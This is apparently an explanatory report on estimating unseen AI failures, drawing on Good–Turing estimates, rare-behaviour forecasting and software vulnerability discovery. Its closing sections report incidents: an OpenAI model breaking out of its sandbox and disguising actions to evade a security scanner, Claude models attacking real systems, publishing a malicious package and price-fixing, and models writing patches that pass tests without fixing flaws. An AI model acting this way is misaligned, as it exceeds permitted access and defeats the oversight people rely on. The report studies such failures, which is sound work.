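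Good–Turing estimates could also test competing assumptions about how fast discovery slows down. *The Architecture of Errors* assumes that, in a fixed deployment, the number of known classes grows with the logarithm of the number of failures until it reaches a limit. With the value the paper recommends for planning, the chance that the next failure after 10,000 belongs to a new class would be about 0.02%. It would be 5% if failure classes instead followed Heaps' law with the parameters used earlier for settings. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how discovery proceeds within one fixed deployment, but a company with a good incident log could do so with little effort.

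### What the log has to record

The estimate depends on how finely reviewers sort the incidents. If they used narrower classes, so that 400 classes rather than 40 appeared only once, the estimate would rise to 4% without any change in the model's behaviour. As with counts of settings, reviewers need to re-sort older records whenever the classes change.

The log also has to record every encounter with a failure. Most public lists of software bugs don't, because people usually report a bug only once, no matter how many users encounter it, so nearly every bug appears to have been encountered only once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore recommend automatic records, such as crash reports from a trial version. Lists of AI failure classes such as Microsoft's are also unsuitable because they don't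 show how often each class occurs.

Their paper describes the Good–Turing estimate as a conservative upper bound on the share of users who will meet an unseen defect. That is true on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, 25 encounters gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of the trials.

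Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider bugs hidden behind other bugs. Only users who would have encountered the first bug can reach the ones behind it, so the hidden bugs can't affect more people than the first one does. This limits the danger from bugs hidden behind undiscovered ones, but it limits the danger much less when developers fix a known bug and expose what is behind it. If an agent crashes in 10% of runs just before making a payment, the log contains that crash many times, so it adds nothing to the count of singletons. Once developers fix the crash, 10% of runs continue into a stage that nobody has observed, and the old estimate of 0.4% no longer applies.

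Incidents that arrive in clusters cause a different error. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Good–Turing to estimate how much a set of language models has left to produce. It warns that its samples arrive in groups, and that shuffling them smooths the curve without making the samples independent. Similarly, if one faulty agent repeated a mistake 50 times overnight, the failure would look common in the log and its class would not count as a singleton, even though only one agent had ever made it. Counting a repeated failure once per agent run would reduce this problem.

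### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to software. Its main example is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds millions of partly random inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Each input corresponds to a trapped animal, and what the software does with the input (for example, the path it takes through the code) corresponds to the animal's species.

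This gives an estimated upper limit on the chance of a failure even when none has appeared. Böhme ran a fuzzer on software that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, nothing had crashed, but 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. If a crash counts as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of a crash on the next input can't be higher than that. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated limit had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

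A simpler rule puts the upper limit lower. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which for 124.8 million inputs is roughly 1 in 42 million. Böhme's figure has the advantage that it can rise before anything has failed. If unfamiliar behaviour suddenly becomes more common, the number of singletons goes up, while the limit from the simpler rule keeps falling until the first crash.

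AI developers could do the same by sorting everything an agent does, including harmless behaviour, into kinds. If 1,000 kinds occurred exactly once in 10 million runs, the chance of an unfamiliar kind in the next run would be about 1 in 10,000. But this figure is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure only if the checker would recognise the failure. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about security, where a fuzzer can trigger an attack without anyone noticing. Similarly, an agent that emails a client list to the wrong company might appear to be working normally.

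The same paper discusses an objection from the computer scientist John Rushby, who saw little reason to extrapolate from tested software inputs to untested ones. Engineers can test a bridge under a few critical loads because it will behave similarly under the loads in between, but software can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Böhme replies that newer statistical methods don't require similar inputs to behave alike. Good–Turing needs only a fair sample of inputs and a count of how often something new appears.

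Böhme's fuzzer saves inputs that reach new paths and makes variations of them, so its sample was not perfectly fair. Shortly before six hours, it seemed to be approaching a limit of about 3,000 paths. Then it quickly found many more, and after a week it had found 5,392. Böhme found that such surges became smaller and less common as testing continued. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for fuzzers of this kind.

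Even an imperfect estimate may be better than current practice. Böhme describes a security company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much testing was enough, and the company said staff decided when to stop mostly from experience.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at scale

Good–Turing concerns unknown kinds of failure. Developers also worry about known kinds that are too rare to appear in a test, such as a model explaining how to make a chemical weapon when it nearly always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast these failures from a small test.

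They begin with the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. Each query therefore has some probability, p, of producing the harmful answer, even if that answer never appears in the test. Jones and colleagues measure p for perhaps 1,000 queries and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

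Extending this line gives the score that only one query in a million should exceed, which is a forecast for the riskiest query in a deployment of a million. Extreme value theory justifies this extension because it holds that the far ends of many different distributions have similar shapes. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

In a simplified example with two measurements, the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line means assuming that it shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

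| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, but anyone who found the riskiest query in a million could easily misuse the model.

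Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

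They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the worst of these were to make it choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no set in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently when it has real tools.

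### Corrections from 2026

Measuring p was a weak point of the method. Asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to cover all harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated asking. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

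Their results also show that testing a single answer per question can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely response. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording that was not designed to trick the model also raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test can therefore include a class of failure and still miss it because of how the request is worded.

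*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also saves effort by concentrating on inputs where a model is likely to fail, then correcting the estimate for this choice. It measured failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of about 1% of the rate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only a model's answers. A tester might find the tenth of prompts with the worst results, generate more prompts like those, keep the worst tenth of the new ones, and repeat. If 40% of the prompts cause the severe behaviour after three such stages, its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models produced extremely long answers. But the probabilities varied greatly with how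 the prompts were generated, and they caution that these are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The most serious correction is that the forecasts can be too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user messages marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, they underestimated this probability for the worst message.

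Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several sources. Some error comes from chance, because ten queries is a small sample, and more comes from tails that don't follow a straight line. The largest underestimates can occur when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, since the line then describes only the other kinds. They address these errors by training the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast. This reduced the average squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, and the typical improvement on the toxic messages was about threefold. The training penalises bad forecasts, so a model could in principle reduce this penalty by becoming predictably dangerous. To discourage this, they let a training step change a risk score only by lowering it.

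### When future use doesn't resemble past use

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the use already sampled. Good–Turing treats the next incident as another draw from the same collection, and Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They did not study what happens when this assumption is false, and they note that people may use models in new settings as the models improve.

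Suppose the company with 10,000 incidents and an estimate of 0.4% lets its email assistants trade with other companies' agents. Next month, 5% of its incidents come from this new setting, and half of those belong to classes that nobody has seen. The chance that an incident is of a new class is then

0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.9%

That is seven times the company's estimate of 0.4%. More incidents from the old settings would have made the company more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

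Keeping a separate estimate for each setting would be safer. In a new setting, the first incident is the only one of its class, so the estimate starts at 100% and falls as evidence accumulates. This may be too cautious, because many of the failures will already be known from other settings, but it would stop a long record in one setting from making another look safe. The company would still have to guess how much of next year's use will be in settings that don't exist yet.

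Gradual change within one setting seems to matter less. Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often recent ChatGPT models would misbehave. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent conversations. So two-year-old chats were still fairly useful for predicting failures in chat. Their main dataset left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and companies that build the models into their own software. The result is therefore weak evidence about the settings that have been changing fastest.

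### When the worst failures remain

None of these counts measures how much damage the remaining failures could do. For example, there might be 200 hidden failure classes, each of which will cause one incident a year. An incident would cost $1,000 in 190 of the classes and $1 million in the other ten. If testers find the 190 cheaper classes and developers fix them, the number of hidden classes falls by 95%, but the expected annual cost falls by less than 2%, from $10.19 million to $10 million.

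The worst failures won't necessarily be the last to be found. People notice at once when an agent deletes their email, whereas they may not report a slightly wrong date for years. But a severe failure can be hard to notice, as when an agent leaks a few records a week. Developers also train hardest against the behaviour they fear most, which may leave it in place but too rare to appear in tests. Ruling out the one-in-10-million catastrophe mentioned earlier, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million conversations without one.

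Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch, and suggest weighting defects by severity. One way is to add up the costs of the classes seen once instead of counting them. If 38 of the 40 singletons cost $100 each and the other two cost $50,000 each, the total is $103,800. Dividing by 10,000 incidents gives an expected cost of about $10 per future incident from classes nobody has seen.

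Nearly all of that $10 comes from two incidents. If by chance one of them hadn't occurred, the estimate would have been about $5, and without either it would have been 38 cents, even though the company's agents would have been just as dangerous.

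## Software vulnerabilities as a test case

Ordinary software is a good test of whether discoveries run out when the thing being searched is finite but keeps changing. On any given day, a web browser has a fixed amount of code and can contain only a limited number of flaws, but its developers keep adding to the code and rewriting it. Security researchers have searched browsers and other common programs for decades and kept public records of what they found. The best records cover vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit, for example to read somebody's private files.

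### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, predicted in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that developers will run out of vulnerabilities to fix. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developers know about it.) Mozilla had searched Firefox with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all.

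Any program of fixed size has a finite number of defects, so the important part of the claim is that people can find them all. Mozilla had seen no kind of vulnerability that human experts could find and the model couldn't, and an elite human researcher could have found any of the vulnerabilities the model did. Mozilla doubts some commentators' prediction that future models will reveal entirely new forms of vulnerability, because developers build Firefox from modules that people can reason about.

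A footnote limits the claim. As AI writes more code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding their flaws could grow at least as fast as the tools improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software.

The evidence for the claim has a gap, because Mozilla's system confirms a flaw by building a test case that reproduces it, and the clearest sign of success is a crash or a memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws that break unwritten rules for how software should work. These flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a browser could send a password to the wrong site without crashing. A search that relies on crashes could therefore stop finding flaws while many of this kind remained.

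### What happened to Firefox after April

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists Firefox's security fixes by month. There were 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. April's total included the 271 in Firefox 150, 41 flaws that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of the 111 also came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases. Another third came from other AI models, and the rest from techniques such as fuzzing.

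One of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20, so the increase came from a change in the search rather than a sudden decline in Firefox's quality. In the stock model from the previous section, a sudden improvement in searching makes discoveries jump and then fall as the hidden stock shrinks, until people find flaws only as fast as developers introduce them. If Mozilla is right, the monthly number should fall a long way from its April peak, though Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet reached the bottom.

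The figures since then do not show a clear fall. Firefox 159, released in late October, came with 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is far below 423, but it counts the patches in one release, not a whole month. Firefox has been released more often since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). If Firefox 159 covered two weeks' work instead of four, the equivalent for four weeks would be about 330 patches.

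Mozilla also changed how it publishes flaws. It used to group those it found itself, so 316 of the flaws in Firefox 150 appeared as three public entries. Now it gives each memory-safety flaw it finds its own entry. This change would greatly increase the number of public entries even if the number of flaws stayed the same, and Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

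Other evidence suggests that plenty of work remained. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a second company's model also found flaws in Firefox. Some of the 81 may be in code written since April, but probably not all of them are. 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026), published in Taiwan in late November, reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier. This figure is second-hand, from foreign media that the article does not name.

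Google's Chrome has followed a similar course. It fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June, according to the same article. One flaw that Google found using AI had survived for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). An update to Chrome 156 in late October fixed 52 vulnerabilities, but as with Firefox, the count for a single release isn't comparable with a monthly total.

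### How old are the flaws that people find?

Monthly counts are a poor guide to how many flaws remain, as the stock model showed. Daniel Stenberg suggested a better test. He created curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that Apple and Microsoft both include in their operating systems.

*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposed looking at the age of each vulnerability, meaning how long it had been in the code before somebody reported it. If tools find nearly everything, they will soon clear out the old flaws, leaving only newly introduced ones to report, and the age of new finds should drop towards zero. Age at discovery is also one of the two numbers in the earlier formula for undiscovered failures.

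The ages of the vulnerabilities reported in curl have hardly changed. In July 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) gave a median of about six years, down from around seven for several years, and an average of about eight. Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026* gave a median of seven years and an average of eight. By the next update, *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, curl had published a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release, and the median was still over six years and the average over eight. One of the 18, dating from March 2001, was the oldest yet reported in curl.

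These figures respond slowly, though, because they cover every vulnerability in curl's history. Curl had 188 before the June release, so even if developers had introduced all 18 new ones the day before, the average would have fallen only from 8 years to about 7.3. The median did drop a little in June, so most of the new finds were probably younger than the old median. Stenberg could answer his question sooner by graphing only the past year's finds.

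Stenberg's other sign of progress is a fall in total bugfixes, since fewer bugs would be left to fix. His release notes contain enough data to check this for most of 2026. The vulnerability figures for September and October come from *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), and the October figure is the one he announced a week before the release.

| Release date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Bugfixes of all kinds per day |
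|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 8 | 5.8 |
| 24 June | 18 | 4.7 |
| 2 September | 9 | 4.3 |
| 14 October | 22 | – |

Bugfixes did slow down, and in September the number of vulnerabilities halved. But curl's maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July and taken some time off, which could explain both. In October the number of vulnerabilities more than doubled to 22, including only the third of high severity since 2021. Someone who had looked only at June and September might have mistaken a month's pause in reporting for a lasting decline in discovery.

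The four releases contain 57 vulnerabilities, already more than the roughly 50 Stenberg had expected in April for the whole of 2026. He is convinced that the flood will end, but said in June that he didn't know whether it would take six months or four years.

Curl's history also shows that software with few known vulnerabilities can contain many undiscovered ones. *A curl mountain movie* (2026) counts how many of the 206 vulnerabilities known by June 2026 were present in each past version. Version 7.34.0, from December 2013, had the most, with at least 101. Its users had no way of knowing about most of them. By 2039, people may have found just as many in the current version, though better tools should reveal them sooner.

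### Estimating the total from two searches

When a search finds few vulnerabilities, that is only weak evidence that few remain. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that Mythos found a single vulnerability in curl in early May 2026, and that other searchers then found enough for the record release in June. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar case with radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, which one person maintains as a hobby. He had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found early in the year. He then received 372 more reports from an Anthropic scanner and found no false alarms among them.

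Two separate searches reveal more than one, because the overlap between them indicates how much both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks. If a second search finds a fifth of the flaws that the first one found, it has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws. With n₁ flaws from the first search, n₂ from the second and m from both, the estimated total is

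N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In October 2026, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, published figures that fit this formula. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that search for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. BigSleep is an AI agent that reviews new code once a day, and Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that runs continuously.

Even counting the finds was difficult. From April to September, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. Among reports marked as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95. But many of those reports were duplicates or needed no action. When Groß counted only vulnerabilities that had led to a fix, BigSleep led by 45 to 37.

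In the summary, Groß gives the overlap as 25% and notes that this way of measuring tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that once developers fix a flaw one system reported, the other can no longer find it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. The estimated total depends on which figure is right and on what the percentage is a share of.

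| Overlap | Flaws both found | Estimated total | Flaws neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all the distinct flaws | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of BigSleep's 45 | 11 | 148 | 77 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% of all the distinct flaws | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% of BigSleep's 45 | 27 | 62 | 7 |
| 60% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 22 | 75 | 15 |

The first reading seems the most natural, but even then the number of flaws that neither system found could be 36 or 3. Applying the 60% to these six months is also imprecise, since that figure comes from a different set of vulnerabilities. And because both systems look for flaws in newly added code, the total mostly covers flaws that V8's developers added recently rather than all the flaws in V8.

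### Why the overlap can mislead

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither is true here. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each search finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each search finds 45 flaws. They have about 32 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives an estimate of 62 flaws instead of 100.

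Using two methods that tend to find different flaws causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Suppose half of 100 flaws cause crashes and half are errors of logic. A fuzzer finds 60% of the first half and 10% of the second, while an AI agent finds 10% of the first and 60% of the second. Each finds 35 flaws, but they have only six in common, so the estimate is 204 instead of 100. BigSleep and Fuzzilli work very differently, so this error probably affects Groß's figures, but some flaws are harder than others for both systems, which pushes the estimate down. Flaws that neither method could ever find don't affect the estimate.

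Limited evidence suggests that different AI models find mostly different software flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same instructions. Echo reduced their 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

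Chao's formula, which the previous section used to estimate unseen classes, gives about 250 further issues here, or about 170 with a standard correction for having only three searches. Some of the 100 may be false alarms that Echo's checks missed, which would make both estimates too high. Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, since a model that searches the same code twice can find different things. Even so, if a company ran one model and fixed everything it found, the code would probably still contain other issues.

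### Why each new flaw costs more

There was evidence that old code runs low on flaws long before AI was used to find them. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Of these vulnerabilities, 62% had been in the code since before the study period began, and people reported those older ones less often over time.

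The decline was slow, however. Finding half of the old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years, and the true figure must be higher if people have found more since. A falling rate could also mean that researchers had lost interest in old code. The other 38% of the vulnerabilities were in code that developers added during the study, so OpenBSD as a whole was running out of vulnerabilities more slowly than its old code was.

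In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) explained why the last flaws take so long to find. They analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws, but finding more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines. In one of their illustrations, finding each additional flaw in a day of fuzzing requires twice as many machines, so finding ten more would require about 1,000 times as many.

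This happens because a fuzzer keeps finding the same common flaws, and each remaining flaw is rarer than the last. If every remaining flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before, the number found grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as *The Architecture of Errors* assumes for AI failures. A tester would then give up long before the flaws ran out, because finding the next one would take too many attempts.

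The calculation applies to one method of searching, and a new method can make rare flaws easy to find. Mozilla had fuzzed Firefox for years when Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in it. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University found around 300 vulnerabilities in Linux with older GPT models. They found around 600 in the same program after organising the models' work more like Anthropic's system, and about 1,000 after also training the models on known vulnerabilities.

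So when discovery levels off, this may show only that a method has found all the vulnerabilities it can. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET thinks discovery could peak once AI has worked through the world's old software, after which only better models would find anything new. He admits this optimism may be misplaced. The peak also depends on developers checking new code for vulnerabilities before they release it, as Mozilla plans to do by scanning each change to Firefox when it arrives.

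### Repairing a class instead of a flaw

Developers don't have to find every flaw if they can remove the cause of a whole class of them. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious website away from the rest of the computer, several times by tampering with the templates JavaScript uses to build objects. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing these cases one at a time. Its staff later read the records of the AI search and saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, all of which had failed.

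Curl's June release shows what happens without such a change. Three of its fixes concerned web addresses with an extra dot at the end of the host name. They are recorded as three problems but may be closer to one failure class.

Repairs can also be incomplete or create new problems. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause, and sometimes they changed what the program did. The six cases were unusually hard, and in some trials the researchers deliberately gave the models incomplete or wrong information, so ordinary repairs probably go better. But if AI finds hundreds of flaws and people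 let it write the repairs unsupervised, some of those repairs will introduce new vulnerabilities.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

An AI model resembles a browser in that developers keep changing it and testers with different methods find different failures. Counts of AI failures also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic's staff found fewer faults in the agent that ran their office shop when they grew tired of pestering it. Similarly, curl had fewer vulnerabilities to fix after its maintainers took July off.

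The comparison with software fails when it comes to repair. A programmer can read the code, find and change the lines that cause a flaw, and run the test case again to confirm that the flaw is gone. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and developers usually can't identify the ones responsible for a failure. They train the model further, which can also change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend, and they can check the result only by sampling the model's outputs.

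Old code also stays the same unless somebody edits it, so OpenBSD's original flaws could run low. When the study ended, 61% of OpenBSD's lines were unchanged from before it began. A new AI model may keep none of its predecessor's weights, so a developer who has spent two years removing failures from one model can't assume the next will be free of them. In Andon Labs' simulated businesses, lying and other tactics that had become rarer in Claude Opus 4.8 returned in Claude Fable 5. Unlike patching, though, training can reduce a whole class of behaviour without anyone having to find each instance.

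Stenberg's test is harder to apply to models because no record shows when a failure entered one. A lab that keeps its old models could get an approximate answer by testing all of them for each newly discovered failure. A failure found in a model from two years earlier would be one that testers had missed for two years. If nearly all newly discovered failures were absent from older models, testers would be keeping up. Some results would be misleading, because an older model may have had the same weakness but lacked the ability to show it.

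The comparison with software vulnerabilities works best for the ordinary software around a model, which stores its memory, enforces its permissions and condenses its records. Summer Yue's agent deleted her email after this software dropped her instruction to wait for approval. Engineers can read this software and could change it to always keep such instructions, without retraining the model.

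## Whether a new setting brings new kinds of failure

Whether a fix made in one setting works in others depends on what caused the failure. A model has the same weights wherever people use it, so if training has taught it to keep going when it should stop, it may do so in an inbox, a web browser or a warehouse. One round of further training might then correct the problem in all three. But if the cause lies in a setting's own software, rules or counterparties, somebody has to find it and fix it there.

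How much an expanding range matters depends on the mix of shared and local causes. Suppose all settings have 30 causes of failure in common, and each setting adds k causes of its own on average. After S settings, the total is

30 + kS

Suppose settings share 30 causes of failure, and each setting adds an average of k new ones. If k is 0.01, a thousand settings have 40 causes in total, and a developer who has dealt with the 30 shared ones has covered 75% of them. If k is 0.5, the total is 530, and the same work covers less than 6%.

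### Shared causes and local ones

The main reason to expect a small k is that failures in very different settings often look alike. Project Vend's discounts, for example, may have come from the same eagerness to please that chat training encourages. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into fourteen categories. "Overeagerness" applies to 43% of the reports, but a catch-all category, "other misalignment", also applies to 43%, so the collection is compatible with either a few causes or many.

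The reason to expect a large k is that a model can learn a narrower lesson from training than the developer intended. A model trained on thousands of harmful chat requests may learn to refuse messages that look like them without learning that it also shouldn't click a button that does the same harm.

Earlier models behaved worse in some settings than in others. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave chat-style safety training to a model that had learned to cheat. The model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's finding from February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse when they operated a computer through its screen.

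### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI gave the clearest account of a developer fixing failures its tests had missed. It had designed a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then let some staff use the model under monitoring.

During one evaluation, the model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, which is public. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and published the result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing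 to avoid the scanner, and told the user it had done so.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When it then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

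OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It also reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates, and it had observed the restored access for only a few weeks. It also changed the model and its monitoring together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without the monitoring.

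OpenAI calls the failures "novel", though its own account suggests that the tendency was older. Earlier models given the same benchmark were also blocked by the sandbox, but they gave up on the GitHub submission when they couldn't find a way out. The newer model kept trying, which turned a harmless tendency into an incident. If that is right, testers might have spotted the problem in short runs by counting how often a model starts to act against a user's restriction, even when the attempt fails.

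The gap in the safeguards depended much more on the setting. Many safeguards judge one action at a time, which works for an assistant that takes a few steps. But over several days, a model can reach an outcome nobody would approve through steps that each look acceptable. Models also have more trouble remembering instructions as a run gets longer, though the same weakness may explain the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

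### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic reached a different conclusion in September 2026, when it assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise included it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security company's database.

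Anthropic attributes these cases to biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of signs that it wasn't. A reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both tendencies before, such as when Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing. The company concluded that the incidents were more severe than earlier ones but did not represent a new kind of misalignment.

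That conclusion depends partly on how broad the categories are. "Recklessness" could cover a large share of what agents do wrong, which would make it hard for any incident to count as new. Knowing about both tendencies also did not help Anthropic's testers predict where those tendencies would cause serious harm. The testers had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

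Anthropic's October report, which disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, also sorts milder cases into four groups. In three of them, Claude went past a limit. It exploited a basic software flaw on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. These look like the same recklessness at lower stakes. In the fourth group, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. This can happen without any limit to get past, and it may have a different cause.

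Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had connected this exercise to the internet on purpose, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require a configuration error or a false statement about internet access.

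### Is a model that cheats in one place a cheat everywhere?

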